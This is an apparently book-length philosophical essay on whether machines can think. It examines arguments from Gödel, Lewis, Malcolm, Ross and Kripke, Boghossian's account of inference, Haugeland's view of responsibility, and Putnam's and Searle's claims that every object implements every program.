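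These are good reasons for thinking that people try to be consistent, but trying is not enough for step 4. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which rests on the assumption that every condition picks out a set of the things that satisfy it. This seemed like common sense until Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Able mathematicians who meant to avoid contradictions had accepted the assumption without noticing this one.

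Machines can also make and correct mistakes as Lucas says people do. A program for arithmetic can follow its instructions perfectly and print a false statement, then withdraw it after finding a contradiction. Lucas claims that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a self-correcting machine, but the theorem concerns systems whose theorems a machine could print one after another without ever withdrawing any. The statements that a self-correcting machine never withdraws need not form such a system, because there may be no procedure for telling which ones will survive.

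A reply in the same journal, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), said that the argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". Much the same trick works on Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he asserts it, he contradicts himself. So it is true, and the rest of us can consistently assert it. Nobody would conclude from this that we have minds and Lucas doesn't. A thing's inability to assert some truth about itself is therefore weak evidence about what kind of thing it is.

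Even if the argument succeeded, it might not refute mechanism in the sense that matters for the dilemma. Lucas calls his target "Mechanism", but he defines a machine as a concrete version of a formal system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says the argument would show that the mind is not a Turing machine. The mind could still be a physical thing that no Turing machine can imitate. Roger Penrose, who defended his own version of the argument, drew that conclusion and looked for physical processes in the brain that no computation could reproduce. Lucas allows that engineers might one day make a mind out of valves and relays, but he would refuse to call it a machine because nobody could predict what it would do from its parts.

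### Can a belief have both causes and reasons?

Everyone believes some things for reasons. The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued in his 1947 book *Miracles* that nobody could do so if nature were all there is. Suppose a fever affects a man's brain and makes him believe that his neighbours are poisoning him. Once we know this, we stop treating his belief as evidence about the neighbours. But if nature is all there is, Lewis reasoned, every belief results from causes that have no more to do with evidence than the fever has. We would then have no reason to trust any belief, including the belief that nature is all there is.

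The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised this argument at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. She objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. We distrust beliefs that come from fever or wishful thinking because we have found that such causes often lead people astray. Chemical changes in a healthy brain are non-rational, meaning that they aren't themselves reasoning, but it doesn't follow that they lead anyone astray. The height of the mercury in a thermometer has entirely physical causes too, and we trust the reading because of them.

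Anscombe also pointed out that "Why does she believe that?" can be a request for the events that produced the belief or for the grounds that support it. A complete account of the events does not rule out an account of the grounds. The validity of an argument also does not depend on how someone came to produce it, so a valid proof would still be valid if a parrot recited it.

When Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, he distinguished two meanings of "because". If we say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, we give the cause of his illness. If we say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, we give our ground for believing that he is ill, though staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis then argued that reasoning involves both meanings, since someone who reasons holds a belief because she sees that the grounds support it. It isn't enough for good grounds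 to exist, as the parrot's proof might be valid without the parrot knowing it. If physical events have already settled what she will believe, seeing that the grounds support a belief seems to make no difference to whether she holds it.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm raised a similar difficulty about action in his 1968 paper *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. In a passage quoted on the teaching page *Malcolm's Argument*, he defines mechanism as the view that a neurological theory could explain and predict every movement of the human body except those caused by outside forces. On this view, the body would be as complete a causal system as a petrol engine.

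When a man climbs a ladder to get his hat off a roof, we explain his climbing by saying that he wants the hat and believes the ladder will get him to it. If mechanism is true, a neurologist can explain the same movements by nerve signals and muscle contractions, without mentioning hats or wants. Malcolm held that if the nerve signals were enough, the man would have climbed whether he wanted the hat or not, so it would be false that he climbed because he wanted it. In that case, nobody would ever act for a purpose. Asserting something is also a purposeful act, so if mechanism were true, nobody could assert that it was.

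"He would have climbed whether he wanted the hat or not" does not follow from "the nerve signals were enough". Suppose that the man's wanting his hat is a particular state of his brain. A neurologist who traces the climb back to that state has found the want, though she describes it differently. If he hadn't wanted the hat, his brain would have been in another state, and his legs would have stayed on the ground. Similarly, a physicist could describe a ball breaking a window in terms of particles, without using the word "ball", but the window would still have broken because the ball hit it, and would otherwise have stayed whole.

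Malcolm rejected this identification because he thought explanations by purposes are independent of the neurologist's laws. He inferred this from the fact that scientists have to discover which nerves move which muscles, but nobody has to discover that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. A creature that never did so would hardly count as wanting anything. But how two things are logically related depends on how we describe them. If a faulty wire caused a fire, it takes an investigation to discover that the wire caused it, but it is trivial that the cause of the fire caused it, even though the wire and the cause are the same thing.

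The same reply applies to Lewis's revised argument. Suppose a woman sees cracks in a bridge and concludes that it is unsafe. Her seeing that the cracks make it unsafe may be one of the physical events that determine what she believes. Suppose a man also believes the bridge is unsafe, but only because all bridges frighten him. A neurologist could in principle give a complete physical explanation of either belief. But if the bridge had been sound, the woman would probably not have believed it was unsafe, whereas the man still would have. So a physical explanation of a belief can be compatible with the difference between believing something on the evidence and believing it from some other cause.

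This answers the claim that reasons and physical causes *must* compete, but it does not show that wants and beliefs are brain states. Nor is depending on the evidence enough for reasoning, since a smoke alarm does that without concluding anything. Theories of inference try to explain what more a person does when she draws an inference.

### Plus, quus and the adding machine

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, attacks the idea that a physical process could be so much as the adding of two numbers. His argument adapts a puzzle from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke defined an odd function that he called "quus". To find x quus y, you add x and y if both are less than 57, and otherwise the answer is always 5. Suppose an adding machine has never had to deal with a number as large as 57:

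| Numbers entered | Machine's answer | x plus y | x quus y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | Not yet tried | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | Not yet tried | 125 | 5 |

Everything the machine has done so far fits both functions, and this would be true even if someone had tried all 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 56. If we now enter 68 and 57 and the machine answers 125, that rules out quus. But it doesn't rule out a similar function that departs from addition at a million, or at a number so large that the machine will wear out before anyone can enter it. Every finite record fits infinitely many functions. Ross adds that even an infinite record might not help, since two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones.

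Ross argues that thought is different. When I infer "the drawer rattles" from "if the key is in the drawer, the drawer rattles" and "the key is in the drawer", my reasoning is valid because of its form, which never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Another rule could give the same results for short sentences but the opposite conclusion when a sentence has more than a million words. If there were no fact about which rule I was using, my reasoning would not be definitely valid, even in the short case. He therefore thinks that a single act of reasoning or adding must have a completely definite form, which covers cases that the thinker will never meet.

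He argues that some thinking has a definite form in this way, that no physical process does, and that such thinking therefore can't be wholly physical. He allows that it may need a physical medium, such as speech. In his view, a machine adds numbers only in "the way puppets walk". It reliably gives us the answers we would get by adding, just as a flight simulator can train a pilot although nobody flies.

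The natural objection is that we can examine a machine's parts as well as its answers. A machine built to compute quus would need some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and an ordinary adding machine has no such part. The two would differ physically even if nobody ever entered a number above 56.

Ross replies that describing the inner workings in more detail doesn't help, because however much we describe, it will fit incompatible functions too. There is something in this. A real calculator has a largest number that it can display, and its parts will eventually jam or corrode. To say that it computes addition, we have to treat these as limits or faults and not as part of the function. Kripke pointed out that the machine's designer can tell us which they are, but then the answer comes from the designer's intentions. (Whether anything in a physical object settles what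 it computes is disputed, and the answer matters to computationalists as well.)

Ross accepts that a falling body fits some incompatible law just as well as it fits the usual one, in which the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. If he only meant that our observations can't rule out every rival law, most scientists would agree. But his claim is much stronger. He needs to show that there is no fact about how the body would have fallen in circumstances that never arise, and limited evidence doesn't show that. A coin may lie at the bottom of a lake with one side up, even if nobody can ever find out which.

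A person's record is finite too, and Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and a sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus. Her past answers fit both meanings. She may reply that she learned a general rule, which was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count", since her past counting also fits a rule that changes when a heap has 57 or more things in it. She also can't appeal to what she would say about every pair of numbers, because some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, and she sometimes makes mistakes.

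Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that she meant plus. Ross argues instead that we are certain that we add, so if nothing physical could make this true, there must be more to us than the physical. In his view, it is self-defeating to suggest that people only simulate adding, as machines do. Anyone who says that we never really add must have addition definitely in mind, which is already the kind of thought they claim we never have. He also says that accepting the suggestion would mean giving up logic and mathematics.

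This is a good reason to reject the sceptic's conclusion about people. But if a woman can mean addition even though her record fits quus, then a record that fits quus doesn't show that something isn't adding. Ross has to say that people have some further feature, which nothing physical could have, that makes their thoughts definite. He calls the thoughts immaterial, which rules out a physical feature but doesn't say what the feature is. An immaterial state of mind lasting a few seconds would also have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums that the person will never do. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a unique kind of mental state, and found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could do this. It is no easier to see how an immaterial state could do it than how a physical one could.

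The proposal also does not help us recognise who is adding. I believe my neighbour adds because he gives the right answers, explains how he got them and corrects his mistakes. If that is good evidence about him, it is hard to see why similar behaviour from a machine should count for nothing, unless we already know that machines lack the further feature. Feser (2013), one of the argument's current defenders, answers several critics in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* and traces the argument back to medieval followers of Aristotle.

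### The Catholic Church on artificial intelligence

The same tradition lies behind the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved in January of that year. It grants that AI systems can perform sophisticated tasks but denies that they have "the ability to think". It objects to Turing's test because the test considers only whether a machine gives suitable responses, not how it produces them. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, includes an intuitive grasp of truth as well as step-by-step reasoning, and develops through a life with a body and other people. Pope Leo XIV (2026) took a similar position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" (quoted in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*).

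Several of the Vatican's reasons are compatible with mechanism. A person could be a mechanism and still have a body, a childhood and friends, and an engineer might give a robot at least some of these. The note departs from mechanism when it says that human beings transcend the material world through the soul, which it credits with the intellect's highest powers and free will. It presents this as Christian teaching and does not try to prove it to people who reject it. It also warns against valuing people for what they can do. It holds that an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else, so on its view what we owe people does not depend on how well they think.

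The note describes spirit and matter as together forming "a single nature", which is closer to Aristotle than to Descartes. This avoids treating the soul as a separate thing that steers the body, but a difficulty remains for anyone who holds that thinking is partly immaterial. When a student works out that 68 and 57 make 125 and writes it down, her hand moves. If physical causes are enough to move it, the immaterial part of her thought seems to make no difference to what she writes. If they are not enough, some event between her eyes and her fingers must lack a sufficient physical cause, and physiologists should in principle be able to find it.

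## The view that thinking means answering to reasons

Suppose the student adding 68 and 57 writes 115. A philosopher who thinks that physical causes fully explain the movement of her hand can still say that she made a mistake. If someone asks how she got the answer, she can go back over her working, find the error and correct it. On the view that thinking means answering to reasons, she is entirely physical but differs from something that merely runs a program because she is answerable in this way to a standard of correctness.

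It is hard to say what answering to reasons involves. It must involve more than responding to evidence, as a smoke alarm does, or getting results that agree with the rules of arithmetic, as a calculator usually does.

### According with a rule and following it

In Pagondiotis's 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland remarked that one could say the moon follows a rule to go round the earth in a certain orbit at a certain speed. Every physical object follows rules in that sense, so we learn nothing interesting about computers or people by saying that they do too. The moon accords with the rule, which means only that its behaviour fits the rule.

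Boghossian (2008) argues in *Epistemic Rules* that according with a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. Suppose a woman's rule is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. If she overlooks one, she fails to accord with the rule, but she may still be following it. And whatever she does will accord with infinitely many rules, much as the adding machine's record fitted both plus and Kripke's quus, though she isn't following them all. She follows the email rule only if she replies *because of* it. The rule can't directly make her type, so it must affect her through some state she is in.

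A thing answers to a standard only if the standard plays some part in how it reaches its result. It isn't enough that other people can judge it by that standard. Boghossian imagines Nora, who has a hunch that the next number at roulette will be 36 and bets all her money on it. We can criticise her belief as irrational, although she wasn't following any rule. Similarly, we can call a calculator's answer wrong without supposing that the calculator was trying to get it right.

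### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, tries to say what that part is. In his example, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference rather than just three thoughts in a row.

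Inference requires more than earlier thoughts causing a later one. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, my belief that I see Aline makes me drop my coffee, which stains my shirt, and I come to believe that my shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but I didn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. The same can happen without intermediate steps like the spilled coffee. In Boghossian's example, whenever a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't inferring either, because he doesn't regard his having fun as a reason to believe in the suffering.

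Boghossian concludes that someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. It helps to explain why a mathematician is upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, while a scientist may not mind. They took their premises to give different kinds of support. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but no ordinary person can see this without the proof.

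It sounds absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", much as it does to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" (Moore's paradox). *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference should have to explain this absurdity rather than satisfy the taking condition. The taking condition can explain it, since the speaker would be denying what he took to be true in drawing the conclusion, but that doesn't show that no other explanation would work.

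### The Tortoise's notebook

It is natural to suppose that taking is a belief, such as the belief that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true too. The regress that McCarthy borrowed from Lewis Carroll shows what goes wrong if we treat this belief as another premise. In the original 1895 dialogue, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, uses an argument from Euclid. Achilles writes these statements in a notebook:

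- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the missing statement:

- **C:** If A and B are true, Z must be true.

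The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it down. But now there are three premises, and the Tortoise can ask why he should accept Z on the strength of those. Achilles needs another statement:

- **D:** If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise also accepts D, then asks for E, which says that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are. Months later they are still adding steps. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one and expects several million more.

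Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a response in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic. The Tortoise believes everything in the notebook except Z, including the statement that Z follows from his earlier beliefs. But he never draws the conclusion, and no additional belief can substitute for drawing it.

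Boghossian therefore denies that taking is a further premise. He also objects to treating it as a background belief. He argues that a premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion rests on the premise, so the distinction relies on the notion he set out to explain, that of a conclusion resting on something. He also doubts that young children have beliefs about what follows from what.

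A more promising idea is that taking consists in following a rule of inference, such as *modus ponens*, which allows us to conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". But the woman follows her email rule by making an inference. She knows what the rule requires, notices that an email has arrived, and concludes that she must answer it. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody could begin to infer anything.

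In 2012 Boghossian saw no alternative to treating rule-following as a basic notion that we can't analyse. He added that reasoning might then be as hard to fit into a physical picture of the world as consciousness is. That would be a problem for the view that thinkers both answer to reasons and are entirely physical.

Boghossian is more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He thinks that we don't have to infer that premises support a conclusion, because in basic cases we have a vivid impression that they do. Nor do we need to reason from that impression to the conclusion. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left can play one when it does, without first working out that her intention applies.

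The tennis player does show how the regress could stop, but only because something in her turns a general intention into a particular stroke without further reasoning. This is close to McCarthy's conclusion that some logic must be built into the machinery. If the machinery can get her from intention to stroke, perhaps it can get a thinker from premises to conclusion without a separate state of taking. Wright (2012) replied to Boghossian's earlier paper that we should drop the taking condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we don't need it to understand inference.

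### Rules built into the thinker

In *Inferential Transitions* (2018), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain inference mostly in terms of the mind's machinery. They assume that thoughts have parts arranged somewhat as words are in a sentence. The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" can be divided into meaningful parts only at certain places, whereas any piece of a photograph of a banana still shows some of the scene.

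On their account, a step from one thought to another is an inference when a rule built into the thinker's architecture produces it, and the rule applies because of the thoughts' structure. Suppose the rule is that if something is an *adjective noun*, it is a *noun*. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will then think that Bertha is a cow, unless something interferes. A system that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a fixed routine is not making an inference, because that routine depends on the thoughts being about rain and streets, not on their logical form.

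This avoids the Tortoise's regress. A rule is built into a system if the system would move from thoughts of one form to thoughts of another whenever nothing interfered. The rule doesn't have to be stated anywhere in the system, so Achilles has no further premise to write down.

It also distinguishes inference from mere association in a way we can test. If you discovered that bananas were really red and someone had been tricking you, you would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from its being a banana. But an association between bananas and yellow would weaken only if you kept encountering one without the other.

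Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a statement such as "If *p*, then *q*" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed *p* for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that participants weren't aware of it. This made *q* easier to process, but flashing *q* did not do the same for *p*. The effect therefore matched the valid inference from *p* to *q* and not the invalid one from *q* to *p*, though both had appeared in the first statement. This is evidence that people can take a logical step without consciously considering whether it is a good one. A defender of the taking condition can still ask whether the participants had inferred anything, or whether something in their brains had only prepared them to.

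Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that having the rule built in already counts as implicit taking. They also recognise a richer kind. They imagine a logician who has concluded that *modus ponens* is invalid, although her mind still works by it. She thinks apples are red and red things are coloured, and finds herself thinking that apples are coloured. She accepts all three thoughts but rejects the step. Most of us would endorse the step, which they take to mean that we are disposed to think "apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured".

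### A machine that would qualify

An ordinary program could have such rules. A programmer could write one that stores sentences and, whenever it has both "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*", adds "*q*". It would do this because of the form of the sentences, whatever they were about, just as the clerk found the key by comparing the shapes of symbols. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that *any* system built to make such steps has the rule in its architecture. They assume that the states involved are thoughts, with meanings as well as forms, so the program would be inferring only if its symbols meant something. But the way it moves from one symbol to the next would not disqualify it. Their richer kind of inference needn't exclude it either, since a programmer could also give it a disposition to store "*p*, therefore *q*".

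If this is enough for inference, the view becomes a version of computationalism, and the contrast between reasoning and running a program becomes a contrast between kinds of program. Whether language models are the right kind is a further dispute. We would also lose much of what made "answering to reasons" attractive, because, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think*, a bad rule could be built in as easily as a good one. The machine that concludes from a rattling drawer that the key is inside has a bad rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count something as a misinference when outside interference or a lower-level fault stops the system from working as its rules require. By that standard, the machine makes no mistake when it follows its bad rule, but would make one if a loose wire stopped it from doing so.

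They acknowledge that their account describes how minds work and doesn't cover what justifies a belief. But someone who says that a person thinks and a machine only runs a program usually has justification in mind. The student who writes 115 has made a mistake by the standards of arithmetic, even if her brain is built so that she always forgets to carry.

### Responsibility for getting things right

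Boghossian requires more of an inference. He says in his 2018 paper that the thinker makes the premises her reason for the conclusion, that this reason can be good or bad, and that she is responsible for how well she has reasoned. We can call someone's digestion bad, but we don't blame her for it in the same way, since she doesn't control it. Boghossian excludes machines because, he says, we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we may blame whoever designed, built or used them.

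We don't now hold machines responsible for what they do, but that can't settle whether they reason. If we withhold blame from a machine because we think it doesn't reason, we can't then use the lack of blame as evidence that it doesn't. We need to know what about a person makes it appropriate to hold her responsible.

Haugeland argues that a thinker has to care whether she is right. For a thought to be about something, it must be possible to get that thing right or wrong, and whether the thought is right must depend on the thing itself. His main example is science. A theory rules out some possible experimental results, so an experiment can conflict with it, and someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Scientists usually resolve them by working harder within the theory. Occasionally that fails, and someone has to face the possibility of giving up the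 whole theory. Haugeland thinks that thoughts can have original meaning only if at least some people sometimes also take on this deeper responsibility.

Haugeland summed up what computers lack in a line quoted by Epoché Magazine (2023): "Computers don't give a damn." Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the idea to language models and argues that care and a capacity for responsibility make understanding possible.

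The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related contrast in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He used Hobbes's word "reckoning" for the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and "judgment" for deliberation in which the thinker is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for the conclusions. Suppose a program reads X-rays more accurately than a doctor, but someone has put the wrong patient's X-ray in the file. The X-ray shows a broken left arm, while the patient has his right arm in a sling. The program may describe the break perfectly, but the doctor will want to know what has happened, because she cares about the patient and uses the X-ray only as evidence about him.

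That difference is real but needn't be permanent. If an engineer gave the program a camera and the patient's history, it might question the picture too. Defenders of the contrast would then have to say whether it had begun to judge or had only become better at reckoning.

Haugeland was confident that computing machines could never take responsibility. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. One reply is that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule herself. Haugeland called this reply "absurd, and even vile", and it may be, but he didn't show that it is false. He also seems to look for refusal in the wrong place. A person's neurons must follow the laws of chemistry, but we don't conclude that she can't refuse an order. If a machine could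 refuse anything, the refusal would lie in how the whole program responded to people's requests, not in whether the processor executed its instructions.

### One process, two descriptions

The replies to Lewis and Malcolm showed that a person can take a step of thought for a reason even if the step has a complete physical cause. The point about levels explains how such a step can also be a mistake, even if nothing went wrong among its physical causes. Suppose a neurologist could follow every cell in the student's brain as she forgets to carry the one. Every cell would behave as the laws of chemistry predict, and nothing the cells did would be a mistake. We can identify the mistake only when we describe the same events as adding. As with Dennett's stances, choosing a description doesn't make it true. We can tell that she really was adding from what she writes when the numbers are different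 and from how she reacts when somebody points out the error.

Distinguishing the two levels makes reasoning compatible with mechanism, but it doesn't show that machines can't reason. If a student who answers to the rules of arithmetic can be made of cells that know nothing about it, we can't rule out in advance that something made of circuits could answer to those rules too.

In terms of the dilemma, this view makes thinking compatible with being a mechanism, so a machine could think. The distinction is still useful if we can tell which machines do. To some extent we can, by seeing whether a system gives up a conclusion when it learns that the evidence was bad, notices when two of its claims conflict, and checks its claims. Simple calculators do none of this. But someone might grant that a machine did all of it and still insist that it didn't *care* about being right. If caring is a feeling,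 this objection brings back the problem of how anyone could find out that consciousness was missing.

### Animals and young children

Making responsibility a condition of thought risks excluding some human thought. A two-year-old who looks for her ball behind the sofa seems to be thinking about where it is, but nobody holds her responsible for her beliefs.

Boghossian tries to include children among those who reason. In one of his examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind it. Boghossian suggests that a child who can distinguish how things look from how they are, at around three or four, may already have some grasp of one thing following from another. He points out that we tell children not to jump to conclusions. But he admits that this is a conjecture about development, and it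 doesn't apply to younger children.

Boghossian is stricter with animals. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith contrasts frogs with piping plovers. A frog will snap up a metal pellet rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, every time. A plover pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith says the plover is reasoning, because it combines what it sees with what it remembers. Boghossian replies that an association can also depend on the content of thoughts, as the depressive's does, and he doubts that animals have the control over their thinking that responsibility requires.

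Other philosophers would lower the requirement. Cameron Buckner describes lions in the Selous reserve that have learned to attack giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed and can't kick. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, he treats such judgments of similarity as a simple form of inference and rejects any sharp divide between inference and association. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* likewise suggests a continuum from mere causal steps to conscious reasoning in words. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that a reasoner has, beyond a chain of causes, a feeling that the conclusion follows rather than a belief that it does. Such a feeling requires less sophistication than a belief about premises and conclusions, but a machine without feelings would presumably not meet this requirement.

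Boghossian can answer the objection about animals by saying that he is defining only the kind of inference that matters when we ask whether a person's beliefs are rational. He doesn't have to say that nothing goes on in a plover's mind. But if plovers and two-year-olds think without being responsible for their beliefs, responsibility is a mark of only one sort of thinking, and a machine that lacked it might still be thinking.

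## What it takes for a physical thing to run a program

Some philosophers argue that, under some description, every object runs every program. If they are right, physics doesn't support the difference most people in this dispute assume, that a laptop runs programs and a stomach doesn't. "Merely running a program" would apply equally to a laptop, a wall, a stomach and a person, so it couldn't be what the laptop does *instead* of thinking. The consequence is worse for computationalists who hold that running the right program is enough for thought. They would have to accept that rocks think, since a rock would run that program too.

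Both sides therefore need to explain implementation, the relation between a physical thing and a program it really runs. This is difficult even for the smallest parts of a computer.

### One gate, two functions

A digital computer contains huge numbers of gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Take a gate with two input wires and one output wire, each of which is always at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts if both inputs are, and otherwise at 0. To treat the gate as computing something, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0:

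| Input wires | Output wire | If 5 volts stands for 1 | If 0 volts stands for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V and 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V and 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V and 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V and 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

On the first choice, the gate computes AND, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes OR, since its output is 1 if at least one input is 1. Engineers decide by convention whether 5 volts counts as 1, and nothing in the circuit settles it for them.

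The dependence on someone's choice is real but small. Suppose a gate like this controls the lock of a safe that has keys for two managers. One engineer reports that the safe opens only if both managers turn their keys. Another reports that it stays shut if at least one doesn't. The first has described an AND and the second an OR, but both have described the same fact. Swapping the names 0 and 1 turns either description into the other, so the two are formally equivalent, like Haugeland's peg game and domino game.

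We also can't make the gate compute whatever we like. Even if we choose separately for each wire which voltage stands for 1, we get only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs. One we can't get is "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It needs an output of 1 in two of the four cases, but the gate's output wire is at 5 volts in one case and at 0 in the other three. It takes a much stronger argument than this to show that everything runs every program.

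### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The ticket machine that illustrated functionalism is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and input. If we take away the coin slot and the refund button, the machine has no inputs, so each state can lead to only one next state. A very simple automaton of this kind alternates between two states, A and B.

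Hilary Putnam, who had once identified mental states with the states of a Turing machine, argued in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07:

1. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering the rock slightly, so its exact physical state is never the same twice.
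2. Let s₁ be the group of all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the group for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No exact state belongs to more than one group.
3. Call the rock "odd" when its state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "even" when its state belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Let "odd" correspond to A and "even" to B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
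|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the rock | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has gone through the states that the automaton's table requires. We could group the minutes differently to get any other sequence, so the same method works for any automaton without inputs.

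Searle made a similar claim in his 1990 address, that the wall behind him was at that moment running Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. He blamed the usual definition of a computer, which refers only to 0s and 1s, since people can treat almost anything as a 0 or a 1. Pylyshyn had written that a group of trained pigeons could work as a Turing machine, but nobody thinks you could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect.

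*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone who knew the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the right picture. But to write down the mapping, they would first have to work out what the program does at each step. The rock supplies only a series of states that never repeats, and a list of the numbers from 1 to 7 would serve the same purpose. This suggests that Putnam's definition of implementation leaves something out.

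### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam has described only what the rock did, whereas a program also determines what a device *would* do. Under the rule that A leads to B, the device would go from A to B however it got into A. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to none of the seven groups. Another possible objection is that "odd" is not a proper physical state, because the states in it have nothing in common except the minutes in which they occurred. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude "odd".

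A program also has rules that a particular run never uses. On a day when nobody asks for a refund, the ticket machine goes through the same states as one with a broken refund button, but the two would respond differently if someone pressed the button. Putnam's method reproduces only what Chalmers calls a trace, the series of states an automaton happens to go through, and different automata can have the same trace.

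Chalmers then answers his own objection. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. With the dial at 1, we let the clock's successive states correspond to one run of the automaton. If that run leaves out a state of the automaton, then with the dial at 2 we let the clock's states correspond to a run that starts from that state, and so on until every state is included. All the rules now hold reliably, even the unused ones. Chalmers thinks that most objects contain something that could serve as a clock and a dial, so Putnam's conclusion is nearly true of automata without inputs.

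He replies that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They can only go through a fixed sequence of states, whereas people would have acted differently if different things had happened to them. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence of states, but it wouldn't answer a question.

It is harder to show that a rock implements an automaton with inputs, because a clock and a dial run the same way whatever input they receive. But if a device records every input, each history leaves it in a different state, and we can map these states onto those of any automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number you type with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a record and a dial to the first machine, it counts as an implementation of the second. Functionalism would then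 be very close to behaviourism, since any two people who behaved alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

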